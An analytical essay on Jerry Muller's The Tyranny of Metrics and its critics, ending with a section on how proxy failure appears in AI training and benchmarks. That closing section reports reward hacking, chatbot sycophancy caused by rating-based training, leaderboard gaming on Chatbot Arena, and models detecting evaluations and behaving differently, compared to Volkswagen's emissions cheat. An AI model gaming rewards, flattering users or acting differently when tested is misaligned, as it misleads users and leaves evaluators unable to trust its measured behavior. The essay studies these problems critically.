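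Douglas Kinnard, a brigadier general who had served in Vietnam, asked fellow commanders about the practice in a 1974 questionnaire sent to 173 Army generals. It had 60 items, according to War Room, the online journal of the Army War College. About two-thirds of the generals replied, and Kinnard published the results in *The War Managers* (1977). History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds called the body count "often inflated". One general wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (removal from command). The survey records what generals believed after a war that had gone badly, but they had little reason to invent a charge that disgraced their own service.

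An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that the total count of enemy dead was off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Small infantry patrols had the best opportunity to inflate their reports, but more of the count came from artillery and bombing, for which officers made more cautious estimates. Enemy soldiers also died in places where nobody could count them, which offset some of the inflation.

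Both accounts can be true. Errors that cancel out in a national total still make it impossible to tell an honest commander from a dishonest one. Even with a perfect count, the generals would not have known whether they were winning. Their strategy was to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them, so its success depended just as much on how many more the North was able and willing to send. Vietnam is therefore at least as good an example of a badly chosen proxy as of falsification.

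### Muller's remedy

Muller wants metrics to inform the people who do the work and supplement their judgment, with few rewards or penalties tied to the results. In his closing chapter he writes that "measurement is not an alternative to judgment: measurement demands judgment". Someone still has to decide what to measure, what the result means, who will see it and whether to attach a reward.

Muller puts particular weight on keeping stakes low. Reviewing *The Tyranny of Metrics* for the London Review of Books, Stefan Collini explains that people who would lose their jobs over the true figures, and who run only a moderate risk of getting caught, do better to falsify them. Muller accepts that rewards can work when a task is simple, repetitive and fully measurable, and the people doing it already work mainly for the money. For complex work that depends on professional commitment, he thinks metrics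 help only if they strengthen the practitioners' own judgment. The American Scholar mentions that he also accepts some uses in management, such as identifying very poor performers.

The book ends with a ten-point checklist. Muller first asks what is being measured, because people, unlike inanimate objects, react to measurement. He then asks how useful the information is, whether more of it would add anything, what it costs to collect, and what would be lost without standardized measurement. He also asks why the people at the top want the numbers, what they will use them for, and who designs the measures. Callahan, in a review for the Kirk Center, considers the last of these questions the most important, since practitioners are less likely to abuse measures they have developed themselves. Muller closes by reminding readers that even the best measure can be corrupted and that some problems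 cannot be solved with numbers.

Muller's favorite successes come from medicine. Doctors insert tubes called central lines into large veins to deliver drugs and fluids, and these can cause dangerous infections. In an American project he praises, hospitals adopted a checklist of five procedures for using the lines, and infection rates fell drastically. The hospitals published their rates, which helped others refine their methods. Muller argues that the project succeeded because it appealed to doctors' professional standards and their wish for their peers' respect, and did not threaten them.

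The example supports low stakes, but it gives less support to judgment, because the checklist worked by making doctors follow the same steps every time, whatever their experience told them. Low stakes also do not always produce results, as the Welsh ambulance service showed. Audits are another way to protect a number. Chicago used its retests to start disciplinary action against teachers and principals, and English inspectors compare crime records with the original calls. Audits are expensive, but they allow an institution to maintain pressure while making falsification riskier.

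### What the reviewers objected to

Several reviewers had few complaints. *Numbers Games* (Best, 2018) summed up the book's concern as people aiming for good scores instead of their institution's goals. Others, such as Quentin Hardy in Undark, liked the thesis but not all of the evidence. Hardy complained that Muller relies too much on anecdotes. He also noted that Muller defends grades as a sufficient measure of students, although American universities now give more A's than C's. He thought the checklist was the most valuable part of the book.

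Collini shares Muller's dislike of targets but thinks Muller misses their main purpose. In Collini's view, managers use metrics to control professionals whose work they do not fully understand, and "accountability" is a cover for bullying. He thinks Muller's attention to absurd results distracts from this struggle over power. He adds that the book does not engage with the large technical literature, and that specialists might want to know how more careful procedures could have prevented the failures.

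The economist Pierre Lemieux takes almost the opposite view in a review published by the Cato Institute. A barber has to please customers to earn a profit, but taxpayers must pay for a government agency whether or not they are satisfied. Lemieux concludes that taxpayers are entitled to measurements and openness about what their money achieves. He blames the excess of metrics on governments that do too much. His argument shows why public bodies need to account for their work in some way, but it does not show that published targets lead to accurate accounts. Such targets led to inaccurate ones in Chicago and in many police departments.

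The most direct objection to Muller's thesis is in Tim Harford's Financial Times review of *The Tyranny of Metrics*. Harford writes that Muller does not seriously consider whether the benefits of holding people to account by numbers might outweigh the harm. He cites Muller's complaint about a university rating that rewards high graduation rates, access for disadvantaged students and low costs. Muller calls these goals mutually exclusive, but Harford points out that they are only in tension and that a university can make progress on all of them.

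A collection of failures can show that a danger exists, but not how common it is. Muller's best reply would be that many apparent successes are unreliable, because people usually call a metric successful when the number improves. Chicago's suspect classrooms looked successful until the students were retested. Failures are discovered only when someone checks the number independently, so the known cases probably understate the total.

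This reply is weaker when researchers judge a policy by an outcome nobody was rewarded for, as they did with deaths in English hospitals and the later earnings of Texas students. Some high-stakes targets improved such outcomes. Muller must also count benefits by his own standard because, as Lemieux notes, he holds that metrics become a problem when the marginal costs of collecting and analyzing them exceed the marginal benefits. The book shows that the costs are real and easy to overlook, but not that they usually exceed the benefits.

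### Judgment compared with measurement

Judgment can also fail, because experienced people may favor their friends or be prejudiced against certain groups, and outsiders cannot easily check their reasons. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that this is largely why officials turned to numbers. Unelected officials are open to charges of bias, and decisions made by calculation at least look fair and impersonal. A return to judgment could therefore bring back the distrust that Muller describes.

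Muller can answer that a calculation may hide the bias without removing it. In Porter's history of cost-benefit analysis in the United States, rival agencies that built dams and canals each produced calculations that favored their own interests. Eckhouse adds that minor arrests fall most heavily on Black and Latino communities, so a metric that rewards arrests can increase unequal treatment while appearing neutral. But critics can examine a biased calculation, as Eckhouse did, more easily than a private judgment, which often leaves no record.

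Harford also objects that Muller ignores evidence that statistical predictions often beat those of experts. One example is *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had begun to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could overrule them. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15 percent longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. If the managers had known something useful that the test missed, their exceptions should have turned out better. Length of stay is only a proxy for a good hire, but it matters a lot in jobs that people often leave quickly.

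Evidence from Nigeria supports Muller. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), the economists Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger examined about 4,700 public projects run by the federal civil service. Independent engineers assessed how much of each project had been completed, and the economists surveyed how each organization managed its staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with an 18 percent higher completion rate, and the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring with a 14 percent lower one. This is the opposite of what a believer in monitoring would expect, although nobody assigned these practices at random, and well-run organizations may simply trust their staff more.

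The two studies test different beliefs within metric fixation. The hiring study tests the first, that numbers can replace judgment, and the Nigerian study tests the third, that people work best when rewards depend on measured performance. The hiring managers also made the same kind of prediction many times about similar applicants, and data from thousands of such cases can be used to build a test, whereas the Nigerian officials had to deal with delays and other problems that no one had foreseen when the project began. Muller already prefers data to personal experience for rare disorders, and the hiring study suggests extending that concession to routine predictions in general.

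## How the thesis is used in debates about AI

AI developers rely on proxies during training, when they reward a system for outputs that score well, and afterwards, when they compare it with other systems on standard tests called benchmarks. Both scores stand in for qualities that are harder to measure, such as usefulness and honesty, so developers face a version of the problem that Muller found in hospitals and schools. AI researchers often write about this problem, but few seem to have taken the idea from Muller.

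### Muller's place in the AI literature

Manheim is one of the few who quote Muller. The 2023 journal version of Manheim's guide to building metrics applies the phrase "the tyranny of metrics" to higher education and recommends that institutions sometimes stop measuring to avoid metric fixation. It also quotes the last point of Muller's checklist, on the limits of metrics, though a footnote credits the words to another writer, apparently by mistake.

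In discussing AI, Manheim relies on Thomas and Uminsky's *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), published in the journal Patterns in 2022. Thomas and Uminsky base their argument on Goodhart's law, Strathern's wording of it, and Bevan and Hood's account of gaming in English hospitals. Their paper grew out of Thomas's 2019 blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, which does not mention Muller.

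*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) and *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) also cite Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern for the claim that making a measure a target spoils it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Goodhart and Strathern, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which applies principal-agent theory to benchmarks, cites Strathern along with Thomas and Uminsky. The AI debate would probably be much the same if Muller had never written his book, although it draws on some of the evidence he uses.

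*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) cites Muller in an appendix for the point that indicators can displace an institution's purpose once people optimize them. Its subject, scientific peer review, is close to his. Reviewers lack the time to verify every paper, so they check some claims properly and judge the rest by signs that are easier to assess, such as small benchmark gains and polished writing. AI makes polished papers easier to produce, so more papers arrive and reviewers can check a smaller share of them.

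In their model, a researcher divides one unit of effort between making a paper correct and making it look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of effort on correctness starts at 1 per unit and falls steadily to zero as the researcher does more of it. Effort on appearance is also worth 1 per unit, but only if nobody checks the paper. If reviewers check half of all papers, the expected value of effort on appearance is 0.5 per unit, and the researcher divides the effort equally. If a writing tool then doubles the value of effort on appearance, the expected value rises to 1 and the researcher puts no effort into correctness. Reviewers could restore the equal split by checking three-quarters of the papers.

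You and colleagues therefore want AI to check claims, for example by rerunning a paper's code, rather than to imitate reviewers' scores. They also propose random audits of accepted papers, much like Chicago's retests. They argue that honest effort will inevitably collapse if papers multiply while the capacity to check them stays fixed, but their own proposal is a way to expand that capacity.

### From a misspecified reward to reward hacking

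Reward misspecification begins when developers turn what they want into a number. Chatbot developers want answers to be true, useful and harmless, but they have no formula for these qualities. In one common method, people repeatedly choose the better of two answers. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and use it to score many new answers that no person has read. They gradually adjust the chatbot's internal settings, or parameters, to raise the score.

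Errors can enter at every stage. The people who compare answers may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The reward model may learn an accidental pattern in their choices, such as a preference for long answers. Training then makes the chatbot's answers longer, whether or not the extra length helps.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law because training makes a measure the target by definition. A school can record test scores without rewarding anyone for them, but training a neural network consists of improving a number, usually one that reflects the network's errors. This puts pressure on the proxy from the start, though the proxy need not fail, since reducing the measured errors often does improve the system.

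A metric can mismeasure its target even before anyone optimizes it. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study in which researchers searched medical records for signs that a patient would later have a stroke. The best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and had a stroke code added to the chart, which is not the same as who had had a stroke. As a result, the model was largely identifying people who used a lot of health care.

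In reward hacking, an AI system earns a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. Thomas and Uminsky's examples include an imitation of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. When the rules allowed it to pass, the imitation learned to pass forever, which its reward did not rule out.

The harm from optimizing a proxy depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines this mathematically. If the gap between proxy and goal follows a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare, pushing the proxy upward does little harm. If enormous gaps are more common than enormous successes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and among the top-scoring options a higher score can go with a worse result. In Neth's analysis, the harm also depends on conditions, but the ones he considers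 are the starting point and the resources available.

### Wang and Huang's model

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to AI systems. It assumes that output quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the system's behavior responds to evaluation, that the system has limited resources, and that effort on each dimension has diminishing returns.

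The system then acts as if it gave each quality a weight. For an unmeasured quality, the weight is its true importance times 1 − λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far evaluation, rather than the designers' real aims, drives behavior. For a measured quality, the weight is its true importance times 1 − λ, plus λ times its weight in the reward. Suppose two qualities each have an importance of 1, λ is 0.5, and only the first quality counts toward the reward, with a weight of 1. The system gives the first quality a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns and 10 units of effort, it spends 8 on the first and 2 on the second, as did the worker whose bonus doubled the weight of the measured task.

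Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities generally get less effort than the ideal allocation would give them, however developers train the system. They call this shortfall reward hacking, which stretches the term, because a system that spends slightly too little effort on something unmeasured may still serve its designers' purpose well.

Wang and Huang's proof compares the outcome with the best possible use of the same resources, so it does not show that incomplete evaluation is worse than none. Without evaluation, the system in their model would divide its effort perfectly, but only because they assume it already gives every quality the right relative weight. Developers cannot start from such a system. They use training to produce both a system's skills and whatever regard it has for their aims, so without evaluation they would have a much less useful system.

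Wang and Huang use the model to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The two qualities are factual accuracy and user satisfaction, and here evaluation covers both. But the people who rate answers cannot always distinguish a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one, so the reward gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. As a result, the system shifts effort from accuracy to pleasing users.

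The general rule they derive, that a measured quality gets too much effort whenever its weight in the reward exceeds its true importance, is less reliable. It can be false when there are three or more qualities. Suppose three qualities each have a true importance of 1, but end up with weights of 1.1, 3 and 0.5 because the reward slightly overrates the first, greatly overrates the second and omits the third. With square-root returns, they get about 12, 86 and 2 percent of the effort. The ideal is a third each, so the first quality gets far too little effort, but developers who used the rule to predict the system's faults would expect it to get too much.

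Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as developers give AI systems more tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. Evaluators have to check how each tool works with the others. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the work can grow much faster than the number of tools. If spending on evaluation does not keep up, evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters.

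Wang and Huang argue that a single score for the final result gives the system only one dimension of feedback and leaves everything else uncontrolled. This goes too far, because a single score can guide a system correctly if every important quality affects it in the right proportion. The difficulty is that designers seldom know how to calculate such a score. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they suggest giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation omits.

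Wang and Huang's last idea is a conjecture, which they say they have not proved and which depends on assumptions that their main result does not need. Up to some level of capability, in what they call the Goodhart regime, a system gains most by shifting effort toward what the evaluation covers. Beyond that level, in the "Campbell regime", it may gain more by producing outputs that evaluators find hard to assess. The evaluation itself then gets worse, and a more capable system could leave its designers worse off. Evaluation might also weaken without any such strategy, because longer and more complicated work is harder to check.

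### Chatbot Arena

Muller's thesis applies more directly to benchmarks than to training rewards, because those competing on benchmarks are mostly companies that want a high public ranking. Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, became one of the most influential rankings. Visitors type in a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

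*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

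Selective publication raises scores even if every version is equally good, because votes vary by chance and the company publishes the luckiest result. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The size of the advantage from testing many versions is less certain, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 simulated versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

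Part of such a gain can be real, since a company that tests several versions and releases the best may give its users a better model. But the site did not guarantee that the public could use the version in the ranking, and a company without private tests had only one chance at a lucky score.

The larger companies also got more data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 percent of it, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received 29.7 percent. To measure the effect of this data, they trained versions of a model on different mixtures of examples while keeping the total amount of training fixed. When the share from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the site's ranking, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Other tasks showed limited benefits. This is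 a measurable case of effort diversion, because examples from the site displaced other training examples, much as test preparation displaces other uses of a teacher's hours.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear in too few contests. After they asked about it, the organizers published a policy in December 2024 that promised consistent treatment, but the researchers kept finding large differences. Cohere stood to gain from the changes they propose, which include publishing every score and limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time. The experiment with identical copies is still strong evidence, because it does not depend on anyone's motives.

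Optimizing for a benchmark can be useful, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) points out that benchmarks exist to encourage it. Researchers who tried to reduce errors on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, had to make real advances in computer vision. But on the measures of AI explanations that the paper studied, simple tricks produced nearly perfect scores without making the explanations more faithful. The four-hour target in English hospitals worked for a similar reason to ImageNet, since most ways of meeting it also helped patients.

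A benchmark can also lose its value because its questions leak into the training data. Urs Gasser and colleagues mention in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, Summer 2026) that OpenAI disclosed such leaks for GPT-4. Benchmark makers have since turned to harder questions, secret datasets and frequently updated tests. Gasser and colleagues consider these fixes necessary but temporary, and propose that every major evaluation expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. They also want several measures instead of one overall score, as do Thomas and Uminsky. Manheim warns that extra measures help little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Testing more school subjects, for example, does not stop pupils from cheating on tests.

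### How far the analogy goes

Muller fears that rewards will weaken professionals' desire to do good work. An AI system has no professional ethos to weaken before training, and in *Scientific slop* (2026), Greenbaum argues that this lack makes AI more vulnerable to bad incentives. Scientists who manipulate their statistics usually know that they are cutting corners, and guilt or fear for their reputation restrains some of them. An AI system has no such restraint unless its designers build one in. It would also lack the concern for the shared goal that restrains people in Braganza's simulation. Training might supply a substitute. Wang and Huang's model allows for this, since a smaller λ means that the designers' real aims guide more of the system's behavior.

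Muller's main remedy, keeping the stakes low, is also hard to apply to AI training. A hospital can stop paying bonuses and still have doctors who want to heal people, but developers who removed every reward would have nothing to train with. They can still limit how strongly they optimize for the reward. Thomas and Uminsky mention a 2016 proposal by Taylor for systems that choose at random among good options instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. Such a system gives up some measured performance, and its designers must know which range of actions is safe.

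Developers can't escape the problem by returning to human judgment either, because training turns judgment into another score. Training on people's ratings can make a model sycophantic, and Chatbot Arena ranks models entirely by people's votes. These ratings and votes are quick choices by strangers, whereas Muller means the judgment of experienced practitioners. But even an expert's approval becomes a proxy once developers train a system to obtain it. The form of the question also matters. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* criticizes Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method that asks which of two answers is less harmful. If both are harmful, the method still rewards one of them.

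Evaluators of AI have one advantage over those who assess schools and hospitals, because they can give the same system a thousand versions of a task at little cost, changing one detail at a time. Surgeons cannot be tested this way. Chicago needed a special operation to retest about a hundred classrooms, but an AI company can retest a model every night with questions its developers have never seen.

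Manheim notes, however, that secrecy wears off as people receive rewards and work out what is being measured, so secret measures work best when evaluators use them once and then replace them. Gasser and colleagues add that advanced models can detect when they are being evaluated. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. New questions do not solve this problem, because a model may behave differently on any test it recognizes. Evaluators also need to monitor models in ordinary use, and in March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that such monitoring remained much less developed than testing before release.
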